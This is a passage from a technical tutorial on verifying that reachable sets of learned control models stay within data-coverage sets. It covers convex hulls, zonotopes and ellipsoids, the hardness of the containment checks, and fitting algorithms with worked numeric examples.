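Take the triangle again and a zonotope with centre (1, 1) and generators (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2):

| Inequality | Value at the centre | Added by the generators | Largest value | Limit |
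|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 2u ≤ 0 | −1 | 0.1 + 0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| u − 2x ≤ 0 | −1 | 0.5 + 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| x + u ≤ 3 | 2 | 0.4 + 0.3 | 2.7 | 3 |

All three inequalities hold, so the zonotope is covered. If the next joint reachable set has the same generators but its centre is at (1.2, 1.2), the largest value of x + u is 2.4 + 0.7 = 3.1, and the check fails. The signs of the terms also give a pair that breaks the inequality. Here both weights are 1, so the pair is the state 1.6 with the action 1.5. That pair may not be reachable, since the zonotope is an over-approximation, but the engineer can use it to decide where to look or where to collect data.

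For a box, the test is simpler still. Mitchell and colleagues show that it is enough to sum the absolute values of the generators' entries in each coordinate and compare the centre plus or minus that sum with the box's limits. The half-space test also works for an ellipsoidal reachable set. CORA defines an ellipsoid by (z − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(z − c) ≤ 1, and the largest value of aᵀz over it is aᵀc + √(aᵀQa). Half-spaces also make D easy to shrink, since replacing each b with b − ε‖a‖ keeps a margin of ε around every pair. With ε = 0.1, the limit on x + u drops from 3 to 2.86, and the first zonotope still passes.

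### How hard containment is

The test requires the inequalities that define D, but D is often given in another form. Converting it can be infeasible because a zonotope with 30 generators in 15 dimensions can have roughly 300 million facets, each requiring its own inequality.

Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, work out which pairs of shapes allow an efficient check. They measure containment by a scaling factor r, the smallest factor by which one can scale D about its centre so that it contains J. J lies in D exactly when r ≤ 1. If J has centre c and its generators are the columns of a matrix G, and D has centre d and generator matrix H, then

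r = max over α of min { ‖β‖ : Hβ = Gα + c − d }.

Each weight vector α gives one point of J. The inner minimum finds the smallest weights β that produce the same point from D's generators, where the size ‖β‖ is the largest absolute weight if D is a zonotope and the Euclidean length if D is an ellipsoid. This is an ordinary convex optimisation problem. The outer maximum is difficult because it maximises a convex function, whose largest value occurs at an extreme point of the set of allowed weights. If J is a polytope symmetric about its centre, given by m pairs of opposite vertices, there are only 2m candidates to try, but if J is a zonotope with m generators, the candidates are the 2ᵐ corners of a cube.

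| Reachable set J | Coverage set D | Difficulty of finding r |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric polytope given by vertices | Zonotope or ellipsoid | Polynomial time |
| Ellipsoid | Ellipsoid | Polynomial time |
| Zonotope | Ellipsoid, or symmetric polytope given by vertices | Hard even to approximate within some constant factor |
| Ellipsoid | Zonotope given by generators | Hard to compute to arbitrary accuracy |
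| Zonotope | Zonotope given by generators | Hard to approximate within any constant factor |

"Hard" means no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP or, in the last row, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists consider about as unlikely. The table omits unions of balls or boxes because they are not convex, and they need separate methods.

The difficulty of checking containment depends on how the sets are represented as well as on their shape. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss et al., 2026) notes that containment takes polynomial time whenever D is a polytope given by inequalities. If D is given by its vertices and J by inequalities, the problem is NP-hard. However, a list of samples gives the vertices of a hull, not its inequalities.

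Exact methods slow down quickly as the dimension grows. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the running time of any exact method for zonotopes with n generators in d dimensions must grow roughly like n to a power proportional to d. Listing all the vertices of J and testing each one is therefore essentially the best exact method. A zonotope with 30 generators has at most 60 vertices in two dimensions, but up to about 540 million in 15.

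Eisenbrand and colleagues give a randomised alternative for a convex D when the only available operation is to test whether a given point belongs to it. Their algorithm applies this test to points sampled from the zonotope. It either finds a point outside D or reports, with a chosen probability of error, that the zonotope lies in D enlarged by a factor proportional to √(d/log d). To confirm that the zonotope lies in D itself, the analyst has to run the algorithm on a copy of D shrunk by that factor.

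### Tests that may return "unknown"

In the hard cases, tools compute an upper bound on r, typically with a linear or semidefinite program. If the bound is at most 1, then so is r, and J lies in D. If the bound is above 1, J may still lie in D, so the result is unknown. The test is sound because the induction requires only that a passed check implies containment. An analyst who treats an unknown result as a failure may miss a valid proof but cannot obtain a false one.

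Kulmburg and colleagues give an example in which J is a zonotope with eight generators and D is the unit disc. The true r is 3.67. Their fast upper bound is 3.89, and their theory guarantees that r is at least 3.10. The test would therefore prove containment if D had radius 4 and disprove it if D had radius 3. At radius 3.8, the zonotope fits, but the test can't confirm this. The analyst can then cut J into smaller pieces and test each one, since J is covered if all of them are.

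CORA can test containment only approximately when J is a polynomial zonotope, a nonconvex shape often used for nonlinear systems, or when D is a level set. Its `contains` function returns a second value, `cert`, which is true only if the function could verify the first value. When `cert` is false, the first value can be either true or false, so the loop should continue only if both are true.

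## Convex hulls of the samples

The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the samples. It needs no tuning and remains a common default when engineers optimise over learned models. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026), for example, confines each search to the hull of the samples used to fit its current model, and mentions a data-dependent ellipsoid as an alternative.

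### Two ways to store a hull

One way is to keep the samples themselves. To check whether a point z lies in the hull, the analyst looks for weights λᵢ, one per sample zᵢ, with

Σ λᵢzᵢ = z, Σ λᵢ = 1 and λᵢ ≥ 0.

Finding the weights λᵢ means solving a linear program with N unknowns and d + 1 equations. In the triangle with corners (0,0), (2,1) and (1,2), the point (1,1) has weight ⅓ on each corner. The point (3,3) would need the weights −1, 1 and 1, so it lies outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) omits the condition λᵢ ≥ 0 from the program, and a solver that used the formula as printed would accept (3,3) and every other point of the plane.

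When no weights exist, z lies beyond every sample in some direction a, which most solvers can return. For example, (3,3) lies beyond the data in the direction (1,1) because its coordinates sum to 6, while those of each sample sum to at most 3. As with a failed half-space test, this direction shows where to collect more data.

Only the samples at the hull's vertices affect the result, so the others can be discarded. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Computing the Exact Convex Hull in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2025) covers how to find these vertices. The simplest way is to test whether each sample lies in the hull of the others, which takes one linear program per sample.

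The other way to store a hull is as a list of inequalities, one per facet (flat face). Checking a point then takes only arithmetic, and the half-space test from the previous section checks a whole zonotope. The usual tool for finding the facets is Quickhull, from Barber, Dobkin and Huhdanpaa's *The Quickhull Algorithm for Convex Hulls*. Its worst-case running time grows like N to the power ⌊d/2⌋, because the number of facets can grow that fast. The exact maximum is 2(N − 2) in three dimensions. In an even dimension d = 2k it is N/(N − k) times the number of ways to choose k items from N − k. For 1,000 samples this gives:

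| Joint dimension d | Most facets possible | Memory for the inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,996 | 64 kilobytes |
| 6 | 165 million | 9.2 gigabytes |
| 10 | 8.1 trillion | 710 terabytes |

The 1,000 samples themselves take 80 kilobytes in ten dimensions. Real data usually produce far fewer facets than the maximum, but the number can still be unmanageable. Quickhull produced 23 million facets on an eight-dimensional benchmark in *Scalable and Adaptive Trust-Region Learning via Projection Convex Hull* (Jia, Hou and colleagues, 2026), according to a machine-written summary of the paper on the website PaperNotes. Beyond about six dimensions, an engineer should expect to work with the samples instead of the facets.

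### Checking a zonotope against stored samples

A single point needs one set of weights. A zonotope contains infinitely many points, and each needs weights of its own. Because the hull is convex, it is enough to test the zonotope's corners, but there can be a great many of them:

| d | Generators | Most corners possible | Corners with only d generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 92 | 8 |
| 6 | 20 | 33,328 | 64 |
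| 10 | 30 | 33 million | 1,024 |

At a millisecond per linear program, checking 33 million corners takes about nine hours per time step. The half-space test avoids this work because each facet's inequality determines which corner to check, but a list of samples contains no inequalities.

As the last column of the table suggests, the test takes less computation if the analyst first encloses the zonotope in a parallelotope (a zonotope with only d generators) and then checks the parallelotope's 2ᵈ corners. The enclosure only enlarges the reachable set, so a pass is still valid. If its generators are aligned with the largest generators of the original zonotope, the parallelotope also keeps most of the relationship between states and actions, which an axis-aligned box would lose.

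Another test uses a single linear program. It looks for weights that vary linearly with the zonotope's own weights α₁, …, αₚ, so that sample i has weight

λᵢ = wᵢ + α₁mᵢ₁ + … + αₚmᵢₚ.

The numbers wᵢ must add up to 1 and reproduce the zonotope's centre. For each generator k, the numbers mᵢₖ must add up to 0 and reproduce that generator. Each wᵢ must also be at least |mᵢ₁| + … + |mᵢₚ|, so that no weight can become negative.

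The first zonotope from the half-space example has centre (1,1) and generators (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). For the triangle in that example, every wᵢ is ⅓. The two generators can lower the weight of the corner (0,0) by at most 0.133 and 0.1, so it never drops below 0.1. The smallest weights of the other two corners are 0.167 and 0.2, so this test also shows that the zonotope is covered.

With 1,000 samples and 30 generators, the program has 31,000 unknowns of this kind, which is large but manageable. In a triangle, the weights of a point are unique, so the test is exact. With more than d + 1 samples, a point can have more than one valid set of weights, and there may be no valid choice that varies linearly across the zonotope. The program can then fail even though the zonotope is covered, so a failure leaves coverage unknown.

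### Empty space inside the hull

The convex hull fills all holes in the data, gaps between clusters and inward curves of the boundary. For the old controller u = x², with states between −1 and 1, the samples lie on a curve, but the hull is the whole region between that curve and the line u = 1. At state 0, the hull contains every action from 0 to 1, although the data contain only the action 0.

The convex hull can contain points far from every sample, and this problem gets worse as the dimension grows. If the samples are the 1,024 corners of the cube [−1, 1]¹⁰, their hull is the entire cube, and its centre is 3.16 from every sample. For the square [−1, 1]², the distance is 1.41.

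Schweidtmann and colleagues propose checking the samples for holes and clusters before choosing a shape. Their method, persistent homology, links every pair of samples closer than some distance, then increases that distance and records when separate groups merge and when loops form and fill in. A loop that survives over a long range of distances indicates a hole, and groups that stay apart over a long range indicate clusters. If they find either, they train a one-class classifier, a function of position whose threshold marks the edge of the data, and otherwise they use the convex hull.

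They tried both shapes on eight noisy two-dimensional datasets. For each dataset they trained a small neural network to imitate a known function with several peaks and valleys, then searched the hull, and separately the classifier's region, for the point where the network's prediction was lowest. The errors are the differences between prediction and true value at that point:

| Dataset | Found by the analysis | Error with hull | Error with classifier |
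|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | nothing | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | clusters | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | nothing | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with hole | hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with hole | hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | clusters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | nothing | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The largest error occurred on a banana-shaped dataset. Persistent homology cannot distinguish this shape from an oval, because both are a single piece with no hole. The convex hull includes the region inside the banana's curve, where the network predicted −5.2 and the true value was about 3.3. An engineer following Schweidtmann and colleagues' rule would have used the hull for this dataset. They say that their analysis can identify only some of the cases where a hull is unsuitable.

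The plain box went wrong for another reason. A few stray samples stretched the hull into regions with hardly any data, whereas the classifier could exclude up to about 3% of the samples as outliers.

If a reachability proof used the banana's convex hull as the coverage set, the error bound ε would have to be at least 8.52. Widening every reachable set by that much would make the proof useless. The error of 0.11 is also only a lower limit on ε for the classifier's region, because the search looked for low predictions rather than the largest error.

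The hull was faster to search. With the team's own solver, each search took 0.05 to 0.11 seconds with the hull and 0.19 to 0.75 seconds with the classifier. The classifier's times depended heavily on the formulation. When the solver treated the classifier's intermediate quantities as extra unknowns, it needed at least 140 seconds, and on two datasets it reached the 1,000-second limit.

Schweidtmann and colleagues also analysed a sulfur recovery unit at an Italian plant. The model's 20 inputs were five gas and air flows, each at the current time and at three earlier times. They used the classifier because the roughly 9,000 training samples had several long-lived holes and a separate cluster. The search took 0.33 seconds. There was no physical model of the plant to compare the result with.

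### Fresh samples outside the hull

In higher dimensions the hull also leaves out much of the region the data came from. An identity that Efron proved in 1965 measures how much. Draw N samples independently from any one distribution, and call the chance that a further sample falls outside their hull the missed probability. Then

expected missed probability = (expected number of vertices of the hull of N + 1 samples) / (N + 1).

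For uniformly distributed points, Buchta (2021), in *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices of Random Polytopes*, explains how the probability missed by the hull of N points relates to the number of vertices of the hull of N + 1. Each of the N + 1 points is a vertex of their hull exactly when it lies outside the hull of the other N. Any of them could equally well have been drawn last, so the chance that the last one falls outside the hull of the first N equals the expected fraction that are vertices. On a line, the hull is an interval with two vertices, so the missed probability is 2/(N + 1) on average.

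An engineer can estimate the fraction of fresh samples that would fall outside the hull without held-out data, by counting the samples that are vertices and dividing by N. If 400 of 5,000 samples are vertices, about 8% of fresh samples would fall outside. Instead of testing all 5,000, the engineer can test a random 500, each against the hull of the other 4,999, and get the fraction with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

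The diagnostic assumes independent samples, but robot data are seldom independent. A state recorded in the middle of a smooth run lies close to the states just before and after it, so it is less likely to be a vertex, and the fraction comes out too low. A better version removes one whole run at a time and tests its samples against the hull of the remaining runs. The result still applies only to new data from the same source, not to data from a new controller. A low fraction also does not show whether the data have holes, since samples arranged in a ring can have few vertices and an empty middle.

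The rate at which the missed probability falls depends on the region's shape and dimension. *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* (2011) shows that the hull of N uniform points has on the order of N^(1/3) vertices in a disc, and at most on the order of k log N in a k-sided polygon. By Efron's identity, the hull therefore misses more of a round region than of one with a few straight sides. For any bounded density on a convex region in d dimensions, *Uniform deviation and moment inequalities for random polytopes* (Brunel, 2017) proves an upper bound on the missed probability proportional to N^(−2/(d+1)). This is the actual rate for uniform samples from a region with a smooth boundary. At that rate, halving the missed probability takes 4 times as many samples for d = 3, 11 times for d = 6, 45 times for d = 10 and about 1,450 times for d = 20.

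Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull. They cite a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull goes to 0 if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d samples and, as they state it, to 1 if there are more. At d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion samples.

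At d = 20 it is only 51, and their own experiments show that this is far too small. They reduced each image from three standard collections to 512 numbers in three ways, picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random, and counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 10 numbers, 81% to 95% did. With 20, 12% to 52% did, and with 30, 0% to 22% did. Two of the collections had 50,000 training images and the third had a million.

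In control problems with 3 to 20 joint dimensions, the hull may therefore contain nearly all fresh data or miss most of it. Because these percentages come from image features rather than state-action pairs, an engineer should compute the vertex fraction instead of relying on them. In ten or more dimensions, a small reachable set in the middle of the data may still pass a containment check, but one that extends as far as the data will almost certainly fail.

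The number of samples the hull needs depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. Balestriero and colleagues found that samples from a four-dimensional flat subspace behaved like four-dimensional data, regardless of how many coordinates they had. Data along a single curve bending through many dimensions still required exponentially many samples. A linear relation between state variables therefore reduces the number of samples needed, but a nonlinear one does not.

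Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy, because image models perform well even though nearly all their inputs lie outside the hull. Barbiero and colleagues compared performance inside and outside the hull across 109 classification datasets and found a modest difference. On average, a random forest scored 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside, and a support vector machine scored 0.85 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect. A good average outside the hull does not provide the error bound that a proof needs there.

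### Enlarging, splitting and simplifying

The simplest way to enlarge a hull that is too small is to add a ball of radius r around every point in it. In the linear program, the weighted average may then differ from z by up to r. Zhu and Burer credit the idea to Maragno and coworkers' *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021).

The larger set needs a larger error bound. If the error still changes at a rate of at most L on the enlarged set, the bound grows by at most L·r. In the one-dimensional illustration by Knuth and colleagues, where L is 0.192, adding 0.1 at each end of the interval raises ε from 0.186 to 0.205.

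Moving each facet outward by r enlarges the hull more at sharp corners than adding a ball of radius r does. The triangle's corner at (0,0) would move by 3.16r, so the extra L·r would not be enough there.

Maragno and coworkers sometimes leave variables out of the hull when including them would exclude too much of the data. For a dynamics model, this is unsafe because the check would then accept any value of the omitted variable.

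If a hull is too large, the engineer can divide the samples into clusters and take the hull of each. For the controller u = x², the single hull has an area of 4/3. Splitting the data into four equal ranges of x gives four hulls with a total area of 1/12 and reduces the largest gap between curve and hull from 1 to 1/16.

When each cluster of samples has its own hull, the joint reachable set must lie within one of the hulls. If it crosses from one to the next, the analyst has to cut it at the border or let neighbouring clusters overlap. Each cluster also has fewer samples, so by Efron's identity each hull misses a larger share of its region. In ten dimensions, a cluster needs at least 11 samples for its hull to have any volume.

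Jia and colleagues' Projection Convex Hull uses gradient descent to learn a polytope with a number of facets chosen in advance. It places each facet against the samples to be enclosed, then tilts the facet to exclude as many samples as possible from a second group, the negative samples. On the eight-dimensional benchmark where Quickhull produced 23 million facets, it used 15, according to PaperNotes. On a 100-dimensional version, its 15 facets separated the two groups with 99.95% accuracy, compared with 57% and 64% for two competing methods.

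With 15 inequalities, the half-space test takes microseconds. But Tsinghua University, where most of the team works, describes the method as a way to find secure operating regions for power grids, where simulations supply both secure and insecure cases. Coverage data have no negative samples, so an engineer would have to create some, for example by placing points in the gaps, and the polytope would be only as tight as those points made it. The polytope also contains every positive sample and therefore the whole hull, so it includes all of the hull's empty space and adds more.

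Jacobson (2026) simplifies an existing hull to a chosen number of half-spaces while adding as little volume as possible. Enlarging the hull is safe for detecting collisions, one of the intended uses, but wrong for a coverage set. *Learning efficient representations of complex constraints for scalable optimization* (2026) has a setting that moves its learned polytope towards an inner or an outer approximation. The inner setting suits coverage better, but it prioritizes staying inside without guaranteeing it. Whichever method produced the polytope, the engineer can use it in a proof after computing ε on the polytope itself.

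### Adding the model's output

Zhu and Burer add the output to each sample before taking the convex hull. For a dynamics model, each sample becomes a triple of state, action and next state. A state-action pair passes the check if the pair, together with the model's prediction, lies in the hull of these triples. Every pair that passes also lies in the hull of the state-action samples alone, so the new region is never larger than that hull.

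They compared the extended hull with a box and with the ordinary hull in 37,800 experiments on seven benchmark functions with 2 to 10 inputs, again measuring the error at the point the optimiser chose. With uniformly spread samples, the extended hull had the lowest median error on six of the seven functions. On one of them, Powell's function, its error was 9% of the box's, while the ordinary hull's was 99%. On a separate 20-dimensional function, the extended hull's error was 1% of the box's and the ordinary hull's was 9%.

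Zhu and Burer also enlarged the extended hull by a ball. On the 20-dimensional function, the extended hull's error was 1% of the box's error before enlargement. A ball with a radius of 5% of the search region's diameter raised this to 5%, and a radius of 10% raised it to 10%, slightly worse than the ordinary hull. In a small pricing problem, the 5% radius removed the extended hull's entire advantage.

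The extended hull has more dimensions than the ordinary hull (27 instead of 15 for one of Shen and Chou's quadrotors), so more new samples fall outside it. To use it in a reachability check, the analyst needs a joint set of states, actions and predictions, which zonotope tools can supply if all three share generators. The existing ε stays valid because the accepted pairs all lie in the ordinary hull, but it shrinks only if the analyst recomputes it on the smaller region.

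Passing the check is not itself evidence that a prediction is right. Suppose the true next state is z², and the only samples are at z = −1 and z = 1, where the next state is 1. The extended hull is then the segment between (−1, 1) and (1, 1). A model that always predicts 1 passes for every z from −1 to 1, although it is wrong by 1 at z = 0. The correct model predicts less than 1 everywhere between the two samples, so it fails there.

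## Zonotopes and ellipsoids fitted around the samples

Storing a convex hull requires a list of its vertices or facets, and either list can become very long. The storage needed for a fitted zonotope or ellipsoid does not depend on the number of samples. For one of Shen and Chou's quadrotors, with d = 15, a zonotope with 15 generators takes 240 numbers and an ellipsoid takes 135.

Reachability tools already compute with these shapes. Applying a linear map to a zonotope gives another zonotope, and so does adding two zonotopes (taking every sum of a point from one and a point from the other). A step of a linear model needs only these two operations, since it applies a matrix and then adds a box of possible errors.

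### Fitting along the principal directions

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees*, fit a zonotope by first subtracting the mean from the samples and finding the principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. They then give each direction one generator, as long as the largest projection of any centred sample onto that direction. The zonotope contains every sample because no centred sample extends further along a principal direction than that direction's generator.

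The five samples (0,0), (1,1), (3,1), (1,3) and (5,5) have mean (2,2) and principal directions (1,1) and (1,−1). Along (1,1), the sample farthest from the mean is (5,5), which gives the generator (3,3). Along (1,−1), the samples (3,1) and (1,3) are equally far from the mean and give the generator (1,−1). The resulting rectangle has an area of 24, only slightly less than the area of 25 for the smallest axis-aligned box.

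The zonotope is centred on the mean and extends equally far on both sides, so it reaches (−1,−1) although the data stop at (0,0). *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the smallest and largest projection in each direction and puts the centre halfway between them. This moves the centre to (2.5, 2.5), shortens the first generator to (2.5, 2.5) and reduces the area to 20. The midpoint takes no more computation than the mean, so it is the better default.

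Principal directions also depend on the units. If the engineer records the action in a unit ten times smaller, the directions rotate, and the midpoint fit has an area of 17.6 in the original units. The principal directions are therefore not the best even for five points. *Affine Linear Parameter-Varying Embedding of Nonlinear Models with Improved Accuracy* (2020) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding the smallest box of any orientation in more than three dimensions, and suggests aligning the box with the smallest enclosing ellipsoid.

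Zhang and colleagues used their fit to start a neural network that predicts the reachable outputs of a five-dimensional linear system. They fitted zonotopes to 500 recorded runs at each of the first five steps, and the network predicted the sets after that. With a margin calibrated on 200 further runs, the predicted sets were 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide as those computed from the true model and contained every test output. But they kept only the test runs that started inside the fitted zonotopes, so this result does not measure how often such a fit misses fresh data.

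### Choosing the lengths with a linear program

A zonotope with more than d generators can follow the data more closely. The engineer chooses directions d₁, …, dₚ and lets a linear program find the centre c and the lengths ℓ₁, …, ℓₚ:

minimise ℓ₁ + … + ℓₚ subject to zᵢ = c + βᵢ₁d₁ + … + βᵢₚdₚ and |βᵢₖ| ≤ ℓₖ for every sample i.

The generators are then ℓₖdₖ. If the directions don't span the whole space, the program may have no solution. Gray and colleagues, who credit this method to Guibas, Nguyen and Zhang, apply it to the vertices of the convex hull, which gives the same zonotope as using all the samples.

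The zonotope's area depends heavily on the choice of generator directions. For the five samples, unit directions parallel to the hull's edges give an area of 12.3, close to the hull's area of 10. Gray and colleagues use the directions perpendicular to the hull's faces, which here give an area of 50, twice that of the upright box. The hull is long and thin, so the perpendiculars to its long edges mostly point across it, and the generators must be very long to reach the two ends. The difference should be smaller for a hull with many faces pointing in all directions.

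Fitting a zonotope also requires choosing what to minimise. The interval norm, a common measure of a zonotope's size, is the sum of the absolute values of all entries in its generators. It is 2 for the line segment with generator (1,−1), and also 2 for the square with generators (1,0) and (0,1). Minimising it therefore does not favour the segment, even for data that lie exactly on it. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) minimises the sum of the interval norms of randomly rotated copies of the zonotope. After a 45-degree rotation, the norm is 1.41 for the segment and 2.83 for the square. In the paper's experiments, the rotations made the fitted sets significantly less conservative.

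That paper encloses a model's prediction errors, and its sets were smaller than those of interval predictors and standard conformal methods at similar coverage of test data. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) uses the same kind of program to find disturbance sets large enough for a model to reproduce recorded runs. On simulated systems and an industrial robot, the resulting models covered unseen behaviour more reliably than the baselines, with sets of comparable or smaller size. Neither paper builds a coverage set of state-action pairs, but the same program can build one if the samples replace the errors.

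### The smallest enclosing ellipsoid

An ellipsoid can be written as the set of points z with ‖Az − b‖ ≤ 1, where A is a positive definite symmetric matrix. Its volume is proportional to 1/det A, so the smallest one around the samples solves

minimise −log det A subject to ‖Azᵢ − b‖ ≤ 1 for every sample i.

This problem is convex and has a single solution. In Althoff's convention, the matrix is Q = A² and the centre is A⁻¹b. At most d(d+3)/2 samples are needed to determine the ellipsoid, and deleting the others would not change it.

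General solvers become slow when N is large, and most specialised methods build on an algorithm by Khachiyan. It gives each sample a weight wᵢ, starting from 1/N, and appends a 1 to each sample to form qᵢ = (zᵢ, 1). It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute M = Σ wᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ and, for every sample, κᵢ = qᵢᵀM⁻¹qᵢ. The weighted average of the κᵢ is always d + 1.
2. Find the sample with the largest value, κ. If κ is at most (1 + τ)(d + 1) for a small tolerance τ, stop.
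3. Multiply all weights by 1 − s and add s to that sample's weight, where s = (κ − d − 1) / ((d + 1)(κ − 1)).

The set of points z = (x,u) with (z,1)ᵀM⁻¹(z,1) ≤ κ is then an ellipsoid that contains every sample and is nearly the smallest that does. The *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (2016), a guideline for measuring regions in medical scans, uses a tolerance of 0.001. *Global linear convergent algorithm to compute the minimum volume enclosing ellipsoid* (2017) gives a version whose error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. For very large N, *Efficient Data-Driven Leverage Score Sampling Algorithm for the Minimum Volume Covering Ellipsoid* (2024) uses a subset of the samples chosen by leverage scores, which equal κᵢ/N when all weights are equal.

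The initial κ is 4.21 for (5,5), compared with an average of 3 over the five samples, so the first step raises that sample's weight from 0.20 to 0.30. The weights settle at 0.19 for (0,0), 0.29 for (5,5) and 0.26 each for (3,1) and (1,3), while the interior sample (1,1) ends with zero weight. The ellipse has an area of 16.0, smaller than either parallelogram fitted along the principal directions.

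The algorithm starts with equal weights, which give the covariance ellipsoid, the set of points within some whitened distance of the mean. This ellipsoid is also the simplest case of the Christoffel functions used for polynomial sublevel sets. Computing it takes a single pass over the data. When enlarged to enclose all five samples, it has an area of 21.4. Changing the units of measurement does not change which points either kind of ellipsoid contains, which is an advantage over principal directions.

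Gray and colleagues compared covariance ellipsoids with both of their zonotope fits, using the prediction errors of neural networks on five datasets. They scaled each set to contain about 90% of fresh errors. The table gives the zonotopes' volumes as multiples of the ellipsoid's:

| Dataset | Dimensions | Principal directions | Hull and linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 2 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
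| Origin of music | 2 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Indoor location | 2 | 1.65 | 1.87 |
| Processor run times | 4 | 1,900 | 2,200 |
| Crime rates | 18 | 42,000 | 49 million |

They write that the hull method is tighter in low dimensions, but in this comparison it beat the principal directions only on the music data. The ellipsoid's large advantage in 18 dimensions is less surprising given that the smallest box around an 18-dimensional ball has about 3 million times the ball's volume. Prediction errors tend to form a round cloud that is dense in the middle, but state-action pairs bounded by actuator limits may look more like a box, which could reverse the ranking.

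### A single outlier

Suppose the samples fill a disc of radius 1 evenly, and a faulty sensor adds one sample at distance 10 from the centre. The smallest enclosing ellipse grows to 7.7 times the disc's area, while the convex hull grows to 3.7 times. Adding more good samples would not shrink the ellipse. In d dimensions, Khachiyan's algorithm ends up giving the outlier a weight of 1/(d + 1), here one third, however many samples fill the disc.

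The covariance ellipse does worse if it has to enclose every sample. With 1,000 good samples, the outlier barely changes the ellipse's shape, so the ellipse has to grow in every direction to reach the outlier, and its area becomes 84 times the disc's. But the covariance also makes the outlier easy to find, because the outlier's whitened distance from the mean is 16.9 and no other sample's is much above 2. The engineer can remove the outlier and recompute the covariance.

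Removing samples is sound as long as the error bound ε holds throughout the coverage set, because the set does not have to contain all the data. Removing a sample can be worthwhile even when it is genuine. Without (5,5), the midpoint fit to the other four samples has an area of 8 instead of 20, and the excluded region contained only that one sample.

Lützow and colleagues automate this for zonotopes. They call a sample a boundary point if shrinking some generator slightly would leave it outside the zonotope, and they find all such samples with one linear program. Their first method tries removing each boundary point separately, refits the zonotope, and continues from every result until it has removed the desired number of samples. A greedy version continues only from the best result at each stage. The third method adds a yes-or-no variable for each sample and uses a mixed-integer solver to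 choose which samples to remove.

### Testing against a fitted zonotope

Let the joint reachable set J have centre c and generator matrix G, and let the coverage set D have centre h and generator matrix H. A test by Sadraddini and Tedrake looks for a matrix X with

HX = [G, c − h],

such that the absolute values in each row of X add up to at most 1. The last column accounts for the difference between the centres. If X exists, take any point of J, with weights α. Its offset from h is [G, c − h] times the vector (α, 1), which equals H times X(α, 1). The entries of X(α, 1) are therefore valid weights for the same point in D, since none can exceed its row sum. Finding X is a linear program. With 15 dimensions and 30 generators in each set it has 930 unknowns, apart from those needed for the absolute values.

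If the test fails, containment is generally still unknown, as expected given the hardness of the problem. Kulmburg and colleagues prove that the largest row sum, minimised over X, is at most √m times the true scaling factor r, where m is the number of columns in [G, c − h]. In practice, the minimised value is usually much closer to r. They also prove that the test is exact when D is a parallelotope, a zonotope with d independent generators.

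A zonotope fitted along principal directions is a parallelotope unless the data are flat in some direction. Its matrix H is square and invertible, so X = H⁻¹[G, c − h] and the engineer needs no solver. For example, the midpoint fit to the five samples has centre (2.5, 2.5) and generators (2.5, 2.5) and (1, −1). If J has centre (3, 2) and generators (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.2), then X has rows (0.16, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.5). These sum to 0.16 and 0.8, so J is covered. Moving J's centre to (3.5, 2) raises the second sum to 1.05, and J is then definitely not covered.

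The half-space test also works well for a parallelotope, which has only 2d facets. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) gives the maximum number of facets of a zonotope with p generators as 2·C(p, d − 1), where C(p, d − 1) is the number of ways to choose d − 1 of the generators. This formula gives the 300 million facets mentioned earlier.

### Testing against an ellipsoid

To test whether an ellipsoid covers J, the analyst first maps the ellipsoid to the unit ball. If the ellipsoid has centre h and matrix Q = A², the mapped generators are the columns of P = A[G, c − h]. The ellipsoid covers J if and only if ‖Pα‖ ≤ 1 for every α with entries between −1 and 1.

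Instead of checking every corner, the semidefinite test looks for numbers v₁, …, vₘ with the smallest possible sum such that

αᵀPᵀPα ≤ v₁α₁² + … + vₘαₘ² for every vector α.

Each αᵢ² is at most 1, so ‖Pα‖² is at most the sum of the vᵢ, and the square root of that sum is an upper bound on r. Kulmburg and colleagues prove that this bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times r. A bound of at most 1 therefore proves that J is covered, a bound above 1.25 proves that it is not, and values in between are inconclusive. In their example with eight generators, described earlier, the bound was 6% too high.

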